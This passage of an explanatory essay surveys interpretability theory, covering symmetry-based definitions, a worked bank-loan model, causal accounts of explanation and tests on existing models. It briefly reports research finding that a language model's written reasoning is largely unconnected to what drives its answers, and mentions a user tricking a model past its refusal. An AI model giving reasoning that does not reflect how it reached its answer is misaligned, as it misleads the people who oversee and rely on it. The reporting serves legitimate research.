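In the loan model, τ could translate a negative x1 into "income below average" and a negative score into "refused". The loan officer's rule h is that the bank refuses people with below-average incomes. We can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and apply the officer's rule. Either way, we get the same answer. If the two answers match for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable to the officer.

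Barbiero and colleagues accept that, on this definition, every function is interpretable in principle, because some h and τ will always fit. A translation can also fit the data and still be wrong. Suppose that everyone in the bank's records with an above-average income lives in a rich neighbourhood, and everyone else lives in a poor one. A translation that labels the model's income signal "rich neighbourhood" would let the officer predict every decision in the records, but it would mislead him about a well-paid applicant from a poor neighbourhood. Machine-learning researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. No one can tell from the data alone which translation is right, so someone has to supply more information about what the signal means.

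Nobody could check this equation for every input of even a tiny image classifier, as the first section explained, but the paper's main theorem gives conditions for a quicker check. The user needs a smaller set of variables, called concepts, that keep everything in the input relevant to the answer, and a translation that applies each word to the right objects. If three yes-or-no concepts contain all the relevant information in an image, for example, the user has only eight cases to check. The theorem does not guarantee that such concepts exist for a given task or explain how to find them.

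In January 2026, Barbiero and colleagues expanded the definition into four "symmetries", conditions on what must stay the same when something else changes. The first is the 2025 definition. The second requires the model to keep only the information relevant to the task, and the third requires its variables to mean what the user's words mean. The fourth requires the model to belong to a class of functions the user can reason about.

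Their example of the fourth condition is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is probably 1 when exactly one input is 1. A student can reason only with weighted sums. To match the model when one input is 1, the student must let each input add the same amount, α, to the total. When both inputs are 1, the student's total is 2α higher than when both are 0, but the model's is unchanged. A researcher who can also reason about functions with a bend can subtract 2α when both inputs are 1 and match the model in all four cases. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

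Three of the four symmetries refer to a user, so the definition can be general while its verdicts differ from person to person. This is the reply to Murphy's denial of a universal definition. Barbiero and colleagues answer the objection that four symmetries may not be enough by saying that researchers can add more. That makes the framework flexible, but it also means that discovering a property the four symmetries miss would lengthen the list without counting against the approach.

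### The Standard Interpretable Model, step by step

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, published later in 2026, turns this idea into a procedure for designing models. It starts with a description of the user and derives premises, symmetries and constraints in turn. The developer then enforces the constraints through training or the model's structure.

To follow the procedure, suppose that the bank's model now receives three numbers about each applicant: wages w, self-employed earnings s and neighbourhood wealth n. Each is a distance from the average, in comparable units. Training has produced the score

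f = w + s + 0.5n

and the bank lends to anyone who scores above zero. The user is the loan officer.

The paper assumes a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies, and limited time or computing power. The officer's vocabulary has one relevant word, "income", by which he means w + s. He can reason about straight lines but not curves.

The three premises are that "income" means the same thing in the model as it does to the officer, that income alone determines the score, and that the officer can follow how the score depends on income.

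**The symmetries.** Under Symmetry I, any change that raises the officer's judgement of an applicant's income must also raise the model's internal measure of it. Only the direction of the change matters, because the size of a judgement depends on arbitrary units. A measure that counted only wages would fail, because it would not rise when an applicant earned more from self-employment.

Under Symmetry II, the output can change only if at least one concept changes. Our score violates this because it goes up when an applicant moves to a richer neighbourhood, even though his income stays the same.

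Symmetry III limits the form of the relation between concepts and output. The paper describes a class of functions by what leaves them unchanged. A straight line is unchanged when each value is replaced by the average of the values at equal distances on either side. With the neighbourhood held fixed, our score passes this test because the score at an income of 1 equals the average of the scores at 0 and 2. A score that used the square of income would fail, because it would be 1 at an income of 1, while the average would be (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

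The developer turns each symmetry into a constraint, using a quantity that is zero when the symmetry holds. For Symmetry I, the developer collects pairs of applicants whom the officer has ranked by income and adds a penalty for every pair that the model does not rank the same way. For Symmetry III with straight lines, the quantity is the second derivative of the score with respect to income, which is 0 for our score and 2 for a score equal to income squared.

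The constraint for Symmetry II compares gradients, which list how fast a quantity changes with each input. The gradient of the score is (1, 1, 0.5) and that of income is (1, 1, 0). If the score depended on income alone, the two would lie along the same line. With one concept and one output, the violation is

1 − cos²(angle between the gradients) = 1 − 2² / (2 × 2.25) ≈ 0.11

With several concepts, the formula measures how much of the output's gradient lies outside the space that the concepts' gradients span. It gives 0 when the output depends only on the concepts and 1 when the output changes only in directions that leave the concepts unchanged. Values in between depend on the units. If we measured neighbourhood wealth in units half as large, the coefficient of n would be 0.25 and the violation would fall to 0.03, although the bank would make the same decisions.

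The developer can enforce the constraints through the loss by adding the three quantities, each multiplied by a weight, to the prediction error that training tries to reduce. This works with any kind of model but doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy the constraints. If neighbourhood wealth helps to predict repayment, training may produce a model that violates them somewhat but is more accurate. The penalty also acts only where the developer applies it. In one of the paper's small tests, a network trained with the second penalty at a single point satisfied the constraint there after about 1,000 passes through the data, but not across the rest of the input space.

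**Enforcement through the architecture.** The alternative is to build a model that cannot break the constraints. For straight lines, it has the form

f = θ1 × c + θ0

where c is the model's measure of income, and training can adjust only the slope θ1 and the intercept θ0. The neighbourhood has no separate route to the score.

The developer still has to construct c from the officer's rankings. The paper's method takes the difference between the two applicants in each pair and finds the smallest set of weights that makes the weighted sum of every difference exactly 1. Suppose the officer has ranked two pairs, one whose applicants differ by one unit of wages and one whose applicants differ by one unit of self-employed earnings. The method gives c = w + s, which is what the officer means by income.

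But suppose that in the second pair, the person with the higher self-employed earnings also lives in a neighbourhood one unit richer. The method now gives c = w + 0.5s + 0.5n. This measure agrees with both of the officer's rankings, but it counts neighbourhood wealth as income. If an applicant's wages rise by 0.1 and he moves to a neighbourhood one unit poorer, the officer will judge that his income has risen, but the model's measure will fall by 0.4. The second constraint doesn't rule this out, because the score still depends only on c.

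The paper's proof covers only the pairs used to build the measure, so it is consistent with this example. The general statement that building in the symmetries makes them hold across all inputs is therefore true of the second and third symmetries, but needs more support for the first. The paper lists the first as an open problem at scale. Existing models either assume that their concepts match the user's, encourage the match through the loss, or correct mismatches afterwards.

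Checking the order is still better than the usual practice of checking how close a model's concept scores are to human scores. In another of the small tests, an ordinary network's scores were closest to the human scores on average, but it put the most pairs in the wrong order. The network with the built-in constraint put the largest share of pairs in the right order.

The paper also applies the symmetries to more than fifty existing methods, which lets the field compare them by the same criteria. LIME, SHAP, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis fail the second and third symmetries because they describe a model after training and place no restrictions on it. This result follows from the definition, so it reveals little about how useful the methods are. A bank that must explain an existing model can use the theory to find out how far the model departs from the officer's concepts, but the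 main advice is to build a different model.

### Tests on existing models

The experiments on large models begin with the first symmetry. Developers often use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to label training images with concepts, because human labelling is expensive. *The Standard Interpretable Model* tests whether three of these models can order shades of red. The researchers made increasingly red copies of one image of a handwritten digit. For CLIP, they measured how well each copy matched the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 two copies side by side and asked which was redder, taking the majority of three answers.

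The models' answers differed from each other in most cases and were far from the true order. Swapping the two images could change the answers of Moondream2 and Qwen2, so these models had no consistent ranking.

The team repaired Moondream2, which made the most errors, without retraining it. They recorded how its image encoder represented a series of example images arranged by redness. They then matched each test image to the nearest example and ranked the test images by the order of their matches. This recovered the true order exactly, so the encoder contained the information and the errors probably arose when the model turned it into an answer. The test covers one concept on very simple images, and the repair used examples that the researchers had already put in the right order. The result gives developers good reason to check automatic labels, but it is weak evidence that the same repair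 would work for a concept like "creditworthy".

The next test concerns the reasoning a language model writes alongside its answer. If this reasoning is an explanation in the sense of Symmetry II, the answer must depend on its content. The researchers repeatedly asked Qwen2.5 for an answer with reasoning and compared the gradients of the two. The violation of Symmetry II was consistently above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the information the model uses to predict the next word is largely independent of the information in the written reasoning, which agrees with earlier findings that such reasoning can be unfaithful.

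This result needs some caution because gradients describe only the effects of very small changes. The paper also reports no score for a case in which the answer is known to depend on the text, so it is hard to judge how low the score could realistically go.

The researchers then ran a similar test on Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that organises its internal state into concepts. About 33,000 of these are supervised, meaning they come from labelled data, and about 101,000 are unsupervised. The researchers kept only the most active supervised concepts and increased the number they kept step by step. The violation fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5 per cent of the supervised ones.

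This is a much better result than Qwen2.5's, but the analysis excluded the unsupervised concepts from the computation, so it does not measure how much the complete model relies on them. Five hundred concepts are also far too many for a person to follow. When the researchers switched off all but 16, the predictions depended on exactly those 16 but got worse. The paper presents this as a demonstration, not as a practical way to run the model.

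### Does the trade-off with accuracy disappear?

The paper's most striking claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". However, its own analysis begins with a reason to expect a trade-off. Let Z be the input, C the concepts, Ŷ the interpretable model's prediction and Y the right answer, and let I measure how much information one variable carries about another. Then

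I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

The concepts come from the input, so they can't carry more information about the answer than the input does, and the prediction can't carry more than the concepts do. If neighbourhood wealth helps predict repayment even when we know the income, a model that uses only income can't use that extra information.

To get round this, Barbiero and colleagues considered in the 2025 paper letting the input choose the rule that the model applies to the concepts. The model could then use one straight line for rich neighbourhoods and another for poor ones. They acknowledged that nobody could then know in advance how the model would treat a new case, and suggested restricting the choice to a fixed list of rules that people can inspect.

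The newer paper adds a second component, called a residual, which can use the whole input:

f = F(c) + r(z)

Here F is the interpretable part and r is the residual. In our example, F is w + s and r is 0.5n. Two conditions are meant to keep the residual from spoiling the interpretable part.

*Isolation* means that the residual must not affect how F learns. If the two parts learn together, the residual may pick up the easiest patterns first and leave F with little to learn. The developer therefore trains F on its own error and trains the residual to correct what is left, without letting the residual's training change F. Switching off the residual then gives exactly the model the developer would have trained without it.

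*Consistency* means that changing a concept must change F's output and the complete model's output by the same amount. If raising the income concept by 1 adds 1 to F's output, it must also add 1 to the complete model's output.

The test of this design used small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. An automatic procedure, not a group of users, extracted the concepts. The test compared an ordinary model of 4.2 million parameters with four concept-based ones.

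| Concept-based model | Residual | Parameters (millions) | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | None | 4.9 | The standard of comparison |
| CRM | Unrestricted | 9.8 | About a third of CBM's |
| Steerling-like | Trained to avoid information already in the concepts | 6.1 | The weakest of the four |
| ICRM | Isolated, and encouraged to be consistent | 6.0 | About twice CRM's |

The Steerling-like model's effect is hard to compare with the others because the researchers had to change its concepts at an earlier point in the network.

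The paper measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. The model with no residual had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model, so the concepts and the simple rule applied to them left out at least 3.3 bits of information per token (log2(10) ≈ 3.3). The residual closed most of the gap, and ICRM, the paper's own design, did best of the four. But with its residual switched off, ICRM's perplexity was about as high as that of the model built without one.

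So the trade-off has moved into the residual, and the inequality shows why it can't disappear. If the complete model satisfied Symmetry II, its output would depend only on the concepts and could carry no more information about the answer than they do. Any model that uses helpful information missing from the concepts must therefore break Symmetry II. The paper says ICRM satisfies this symmetry, but that can be true only of the model with the residual off.

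The officer would notice the difference with an applicant whose income is 0.2 above average and whose neighbourhood is one unit poorer than average. The interpretable part, which the officer understands, gives 0.2, which is above the cut-off, but the residual subtracts 0.5. The bank therefore refuses an applicant whom the interpretable part alone would have accepted.

Isolation and consistency are still useful because they let the bank measure how much of each score comes from each part. The bank could then send cases like this one to a person. In the experiment, ICRM's response to a change in a concept was the same with the residual on or off. In both ICRM and the model without a residual, setting a group of related concepts to 1 more than doubled the probability of the corresponding words. The increase was smaller in the model with an unrestricted residual.

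However, consistency covers changes to a concept inside the model while the input stays the same. If the applicant really earns more, the input changes too, and the residual may change with it. Suppose the residual were 0.5n − 0.5w. Raising the income concept by 1 would still add 1 to the score, but an actual wage rise of 1 would add only 0.5. This could happen with ICRM, whose residual can reuse information about the concepts. To find out how a higher wage would affect his score, the applicant would therefore need the bank to run the whole model on the new wage.

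The trade-off disappears if the concepts contain all the relevant information and the user can follow the best rule for combining them. The original loan model meets both conditions if we judge it only by how well it reproduces the bank's scoring rule. The experiment shows that 623 concepts are far too few for children's stories, and adding thousands more would conflict with the premise that the user has limited computing power.

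### Who supplies the premises?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* states that its premises come from outside the theory. It compares choosing them to choosing postulates in geometry, where replacing Euclid's gives a different but equally consistent geometry. Different premises likewise give a different theory of interpretability. Once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is objective, and researchers can calculate it.

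We can try this on the people who ask about the bank's model. For the score w + s + 0.5n, the violation of the second constraint depends on each person's vocabulary.

| User | Vocabulary | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wages, self-employed earnings, neighbourhood wealth | 0 |
| Loan officer | Income | 0.11 |
| Applicant | Wages | 0.56 |
| Regulator | Neighbourhood wealth | 0.89 |

These numbers can be calculated from the vocabularies. This is an advance on van Fraassen's account, which left much of the evaluation to context.

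The theory can also reveal some conflicts between users. Suppose the officer and the regulator each insist on a model whose score depends only on their own concept. The score would then have to stay the same whenever income stays the same, and also whenever neighbourhood wealth stays the same. Since the two can vary separately, the symmetries show, before anyone trains a model, that only a model giving every applicant the same score could meet both demands. The conflict disappears if each learns the other's word, though this may not be easy when there are hundreds of words.

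The theory doesn't provide a way to decide whose vocabulary the bank should use, or who should give way when vocabularies can't be combined. These questions concern conflicts between real stakeholders, and it would be unfair to expect a mathematical definition alone to answer them. But a theory that leaves them open has not met the sixth requirement.

A more serious limitation is that the parameter describes what a user can *understand*, whereas the applicant, the officer and the regulator differ mainly in what they *ask*. In the original loan model, the score is the income. If all three users have the words "income" and "neighbourhood wealth" and can reason about straight lines, the model satisfies all three symmetries for each of them. Yet the regulator still doesn't know that people from poor neighbourhoods get lower scores on average, because that depends on who applies to the bank, and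 the symmetries restrict only the function. The applicant still has to work out what to change, and the officer still doesn't know whether similar applicants repaid.

A defender could add a premise for each kind of question and derive further constraints, because the procedure accepts almost any premise. The paper's introductory example, a model whose output must not depend on the order of its inputs, goes through all the same steps even though it has no particular connection with human understanding. The procedure is therefore a way of turning requirements into models. The theory's claims about interpretability are all in the three premises about bounded users, and those premises need their own evidence.

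The paper describes three ways to falsify claims made within the theory. Mathematics can show that a model does not satisfy a symmetry. Benchmarks can refute the claim that a model under some constraint cannot perform a task. User studies can refute the claim that people can predict or control a model's behaviour on new inputs.

The first two partly meet the fourth requirement, that a theory allow tests that could count against it, but neither tests whether the premises describe what people need. The third could do so, though the paper reports no such study. It argues that the formal properties need no user study, since only the choice of premises and the presentation of the results depend on people. That is correct for checking whether a model satisfies Constraint II, but finding out whether satisfying it helps loan officers requires asking them.

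The 2025 definition defined interpretability as the user's ability to predict the model. In the newer theory, a model is interpretable if it satisfies the three premises, and successful prediction should follow. This makes the theory easier to test, because people might fail to predict a model that satisfies all three. After such a failure, researchers could reject the premises in general, or decide that the premises were wrong for those particular users and try others. Only the first response would count against the theory, so researchers would need to state before the study which users the premises are supposed to describe.

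### Structure that people have no words for

A different objection is that starting from human concepts may distract researchers from what a model is doing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise it against the four symmetries of January in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They call it a streetlight effect, meaning that people search where it is easiest to look. Researchers who accept only structure that respects human-chosen symmetries may overlook other structure that materially affects the model's behaviour.

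Joshi and colleagues argue that what people can discover about a system depends on how they can interact with it. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look alike and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A network may likewise contain distinctions that appear only under the right experiment, and people may have to invent words for them. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. A theory with a fixed human vocabulary could not have included those concepts until someone had found them by other means.

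A bank's model could similarly have learned that people whose pay arrives on irregular dates are more likely to default. If the officer has no word for this pattern, a model restricted to his vocabulary can't use it, and an explanation with the same restriction can't include it.

Second, they complain that the symmetries are not clearly connected to actual failures. They want to know what goes wrong in practice when an explanation method violates a given symmetry.

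*The Standard Interpretable Model* does not discuss either point, but it contains material for a partial reply to the complaint about failures. A model that satisfies the second symmetry only near its training data may respond unexpectedly when someone changes a concept for a new input, and the small tests show how such gaps arise. The paper does not show how large a violation has to be before it misleads users.

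The reply to the streetlight objection would be that the residual keeps whatever the vocabulary leaves out. The model can still use irregular pay dates, and the bank can measure how much the residual contributes. The paper also argues against starting from features that researchers discover inside a network, because people must then work out what each feature means. They may have to do this again with every release, since a new version of the model may have an entirely different set of features.

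This reply shows that the theory does not have to ignore unfamiliar structure, but the residual measures only how much of it there is, not what it consists of. For the small language models, the residual accounted for most of the difference between a very poor model and a fairly good one. Joshi and colleagues warn about this situation, in which much of what matters to the output lies outside the concepts that people chose. The officer could use the irregular pay dates if somebody identified the pattern and taught him a word for it. The theory could accept the new word as a premise, but it has no method for finding that word.

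Joshi and colleagues think the way to find such structure is through causal experiments on the network, combined with explicit assumptions about identifiability. They describe this approach and the symmetries as complementary, since the symmetries specify what an explanation should be insensitive to and identifiability determines which explanations the evidence can tell apart. *The Standard Interpretable Model* leaves open whether its three premises cover everything interpretability requires or there are more symmetries to find.

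## Causal models as an account of explanation

A rejected loan applicant who asks what would have changed the decision is asking a causal question, and so is a developer who switches off part of a network to see whether a behaviour disappears. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a theory that gives such questions exact meanings. Some researchers think that explaining a model is fundamentally a matter of answering causal questions about it. If they are right, most of the theory needed for interpretability already exists.

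### Three levels of causal question

Pearl's theory starts from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that state what produces each one. *Exogenous* variables have causes outside the model, which gives only their probability distribution. Every other variable is *endogenous* and has an equation that fixes its value. For the bank's applicants, one such model is

income: x1 = u1

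neighbourhood wealth: x2 = 0.8 × x1 + 0.6 × u2

score: f = x1

where u1 and u2 are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They stand for everything else that affects people's incomes and where they live. The equations reproduce the correlation of 0.8 between income and neighbourhood wealth. Each equation also has a direction: here income helps to determine where people live, and not the other way round.

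An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we move everyone to a neighbourhood with a wealth of −1, x2 no longer depends on income, but incomes and scores stay as they were.

A rival model reverses the direction:

neighbourhood wealth: x2 = u2

income: x1 = 0.8 × x2 + 0.6 × u1

score: f = x1

This could be right if people in rich neighbourhoods hear about better jobs. The two models predict exactly the same records, so we cannot use the bank's files to work out which is true. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the models agree only at the lowest. The man in the last row is a refused applicant with an income of −0.5 and a neighbourhood wealth of −1.

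| Level | Question | Answer if income affects neighbourhood | Answer if neighbourhood affects income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What is the average score of applicants from neighbourhoods at −1? | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Intervention | What would the average score be if everyone moved to such a neighbourhood? | 0 | −0.8 |
| Counterfactual | What would this man have scored if he had lived in an average neighbourhood? | −0.5 | 0.3 |

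To answer the counterfactual question, we work out the man's exogenous values, make the change and recalculate. In the second model, his income of −0.5 equals 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × u1, so u1 is 0.5. In an average neighbourhood, his income and his score would have been 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the bank would have lent to him. In the first model, his income would not have changed and the bank would still have refused him. Anyone who tells him that moving house would not help is therefore assuming something like the first model.

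Each level needs stronger evidence than the one below. An experiment that moved people at random would settle the second row, but experiments don't always settle the third. Suppose a bank assigns borrowers at random to a budgeting course, and half of each group repays. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may cause everyone who would have defaulted to repay and everyone who would have repaid to default. Both possibilities fit the experiment, but they imply different answers to whether a particular borrower who took the course and defaulted would have repaid without it.

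### The software and the world

The bank's software has its own causal model, f = x1, which the bank knows exactly and which stays the same whichever model of the world is right. (Interventional Shapley values intervene only on this model.)

Karimi treats a neural network as a causal model in which the values in its layers and its output are endogenous variables, while the particular input and any randomness in the computation are exogenous. The developer can read every equation in this model and set any internal value. Researchers can't do this with a real-world system such as a labour market, so they have to infer its causal model from records, occasional experiments and assumptions.

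This also makes some counterfactuals about networks easier to work out. The exogenous values are hard to determine when the counterfactual is about a person, but for a network they are the input and the random choices. A developer can run the same input again with one internal value changed and see what the network would have done. But Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. One reason is that somebody has to specify what stays fixed. The problem is most serious for claims about concepts. A rerun shows the effect of changing a particular number, but unless we know which numbers carry information about threats, it doesn't show what would have happened if the network had "recognised a threat".

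The four people who ask about the loan model need different parts of this account. The developer needs only the causal model of the software. The loan officer can look up whether similar applicants repaid. That is a question of association, as is the regulator's question about average scores in poor neighbourhoods. The applicant needs both causal models, the one of the software to find the score he must reach and the other to find out how his actions would change his score.

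### Advice that works outside the software

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, works out what the applicant's case requires. He separates explanations of a model's behaviour from *action-guiding* explanations, which people can rely on when they act. In his example, adapted from earlier work by Karimi and others, a bank lends if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and people's savings depend partly on what they earn:

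savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

Customers with savings of more than 1,000,000 also rent a safe-deposit box. Since every past applicant with a box got a loan, a model trained on the bank's records might learn that a box guarantees approval. That rule correctly describes the records, but it would be absurd to advise a refused applicant to rent a box.

An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If the bank enters a higher income but leaves his savings unchanged, he appears to need an income just over 100,000. But if he really earns more, he will also save more. Each extra unit of income adds 1 to his total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through his savings, so an income just over 85,000 is enough.

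The lower figure is correct only if the applicant keeps saving as before. If he is told only that he needs to earn a little over 85,000, he might spend some of his savings and be refused again. Beckers therefore adds two lists to every explanation. One contains the variables that keep their actual values (here the initial deposit of 2,500), and the other contains the variables that nobody may interfere with (here the savings). Beckers makes the same correction to explanations of why an outcome is guaranteed. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 lead to a total of 250,000 and a loan, but an applicant who then spends 20,000 of the savings has a total of 150,000.

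A variable can matter even when no change to it would have changed the outcome. A man who earns 250,000 and deposited 50,000 would have got his loan with no income at all. Beckers still counts his income as an *actual cause* of the approval, because an income of 250,000 is enough by itself and an income of 200,000 is not. The man would want to know this if he were thinking of taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending his savings.

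Beckers proved that all these distinctions disappear if no input affects another. The figures of 85,000 and 100,000, for instance, would then be the same. Many methods for generating recourse advice make this assumption, although it rarely holds for real applicants. His own definitions assume perfect knowledge of a causal model without randomness, so they specify what correct advice would be, but a bank would seldom have the information to give it.

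### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi generalises this point to the whole field. He calls explainable AI "causality in disguise" and argues that explanations do have a correct answer to be compared with, namely the causal model of whatever system the question is about. He groups existing methods by six questions:

1. What explains how the data are distributed?
2. Which underlying factors produce the data?
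3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal parts work?
5. Why did it make this decision?
6. Why would it have decided differently if the input had been different?

He assigns the first two to association, the next two to intervention and the last two to counterfactuals. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. His first theorem is that the true causal model is *sufficient* to answer all six questions if it has no cycles or unmeasured common causes and its exogenous variables are well defined. His second is that it is *necessary*, meaning that any causal model that differs from the true one in an equation, or in the distribution of an exogenous variable, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

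Sufficiency is nearly true by definition, because an answer counts as correct when it matches the true causal model's answer. The necessity theorem restates its assumption that the six questions are "separating", which means that at least one of them has different answers in any two different causal models in the class under study. If a model differs from the true one, then some question has a different answer in that model, and that answer is wrong by definition.

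The argument therefore depends on whether the six questions are separating, and without some restriction they are not. In the first loan model, we could replace x1 = u1 with x1 = 2 × u1 and halve the standard deviation of u1. This changes an equation and a distribution, but every question about incomes, neighbourhoods and scores still has the same answer. Karimi could exclude such rewritten models from the class. He could also treat the second question as a question about u1 itself, but then the theorem would amount to the claim that nobody can state the true causal model without knowing it.

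The appendix does make a more substantial argument, that models predicting the same records can differ in the direction of a causal link, and that intervening on the link will distinguish them. This is correct, as the two loan models illustrate. It shows that records alone don't determine the answers to causal questions, which researchers in causal inference have long accepted.

Even a fully general theorem would show only that *someone who wants all six answers* needs the whole causal model. The developer can use either loan model to work out correctly what would happen if she deleted the neighbourhood figure from the software, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the world. The proof also mixes the two kinds of causal model. For the third question, about how a model turns inputs into outputs, Karimi warns of hidden common causes and reversed causation. These can mislead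 someone studying records of inputs and outputs, but not a bank that can run its software on any input it likes.

Karimi answers the charge of tautology by saying that the theorems define an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier that anyone could build for a task, which researchers approach but rarely reach. An ideal can be useful even if the theorem about it is trivial, and this one shows why attribution methods that answer different causal questions disagree. But the comparison is imperfect. We can tell whether a classifier is improving by measuring its errors on new cases. It is harder to tell whether an explanation of an applicant's case is getting closer to the truth, because we can't observe what would have happened to the applicant under different circumstances.

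He concedes that inferring causes from data usually requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes. He also concedes that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that even unlimited records are often consistent with several causal models. He accepts that he may be exchanging one hard problem for an equally hard one, but he prefers researchers to tackle it openly. He still thinks partial causal models are worth having, because usually only one mechanism changes when circumstances change. For example, a recession may alter what determines people's incomes without altering how a given income affects their savings.

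Karimi's other two concessions matter more for a unified theory. First, he accepts that no single division into variables is correct for everyone. He describes research on the internals of networks as successful and exact causal discovery, but people cannot follow billions of variables. Second, he accepts that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's aim. Correlations may be enough to detect a bias, for example, but not to advise someone what to do. So the true causal model determines whether an answer is right, but not which answer a particular person needs.

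### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers who make a claim about a network to state the exact quantity they are trying to find (the *estimand*), the interventions the claim concerns, and the alternatives the evidence leaves open. This is much less than a complete causal model. They call a set of alternatives an equivalence class if researchers can't distinguish them using the evidence. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions narrow it to one value or one such class. The bank's records identify the average score in each neighbourhood but not the effect of moving house, because the two loan models both fit the records but imply different effects.

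The running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, a researcher might find that certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces those activations and the rate of refusal changes. This shows that they influence refusal on the prompts tested, but other parts of the network may be able to produce it too. At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes one case in which a user tricked the model into helping, and asks which change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer may not hold for other prompts.

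Evidence at the right level can still be consistent with several answers, as it was with the reasoning shortcuts in the previous section. A researcher looking for the part of a network that represents a text's tone may find a part that represents a mixture of tone and topic if all her positive texts are about films and all her negative ones are about politics. Collecting texts in which tone and topic vary independently would remove the ambiguity.

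The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour may only require finding a group of dimensions that together carry a concept, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual dimensions. This comes close to the second of the six requirements, a ranking of explanations for a stated purpose, because the purpose determines which differences between explanations matter. So far it is a research proposal, and they list as an open question what the weakest sufficient conditions for each task are.

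They also ran a pilot audit to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. Each claim received two ratings from 1 to 3, one for the causal level of its evidence and one for the causal level of its wording. For evidence, predicting a property from activations counted as level 1, and switching off or replacing activations counted as level 2. For wording, "correlates with" counted as level 1, "mediates" as level 2, and "encodes" or "*the* circuit" as level 3. One claim had no valid rating for its evidence, which left 185.

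| Wording compared with evidence | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No higher | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level higher | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels higher | 23 | 12.4% |

In total, 53.5 per cent of the claims had a gap, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent. The average was 64 per cent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent for applied papers.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of ratings under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the evidence, 0.56 for the level of the wording and 0.56 for the gap, so only the ratings of the evidence met the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged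 from 34.4 per cent for one model to 65.6 per cent for another, and Opus 4.5's figure fell to 41.9 per cent with the fixed prompt. Agreement between language models also doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they learned from much of the same text.

The deeper difficulty is deciding what the words mean. The raters treated "encodes" as a level 3 word, but a checklist for researchers in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By that standard, some of the two-level gaps would disappear. Joshi and colleagues report that the overall share falls to 47.0 per cent if they reclassify 12 claims whose gap depends only on a definite article or a conventional verb. They don't take a gap to mean that a finding is wrong. The audit is good evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but weak evidence about how often researchers overclaim.

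### What the asker already knows

Neither Karimi's theorems nor this framework includes the person who receives the explanation. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, do include her, by representing what she knows as the set of situations that she considers possible. Something explains an event to her if it meets four conditions:

1. The event happened in every situation she considers possible, so she doesn't doubt the event itself.
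2. In every such situation where the proposed explanation is true, it is a cause of the event.
3. No part of the explanation would meet the second condition without the rest.
4. She considers it possible that the explanation is true and possible that it is false, so it would be news to her.

"Cause" has a technical meaning here. Roughly, A caused B if changing A would have prevented B, perhaps after setting some other variables to suitable values. The last clause covers cases where something else would have produced B anyway. If two people each drop a match in a dry forest and either match alone would burn it down, each match is a cause of the fire, because the fire would have depended on it if the other had not been dropped.

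The same causal model can therefore provide different explanations for different people. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose income is below a cut-off, which is normally −1 but rises to 0 in months when the bank is short of funds. It also refuses anyone with an unpaid debt on the credit register. To keep the example small, let incomes be either −0.5 or 0.5. The refused applicant knows his income but not this month's cut-off. The loan officer knows the cut-off but hasn't opened the file. Neither has checked the register, where a debt could appear by mistake. They both know how the bank decides and that it refused the application, which leaves these possibilities:

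| Income | Cut-off | Unpaid debt on the register | Possible for the applicant | Possible for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | −1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row shows what happened. "The cut-off was 0 this month" explains the refusal to the applicant, because he didn't know it and it is a cause of the refusal in both of the situations he considers possible in which it is true. It explains nothing to the officer, who already knew it. For the officer, the explanation is "his income is −0.5", which the applicant already knew. A journalist who knew neither fact would need both, since a low income leads to refusal only under the high cut-off. "There is a debt on the register" also meets the four conditions for each of them, although it is false. Halpern and Pearl treat the requirement that an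 explanation be true as optional.

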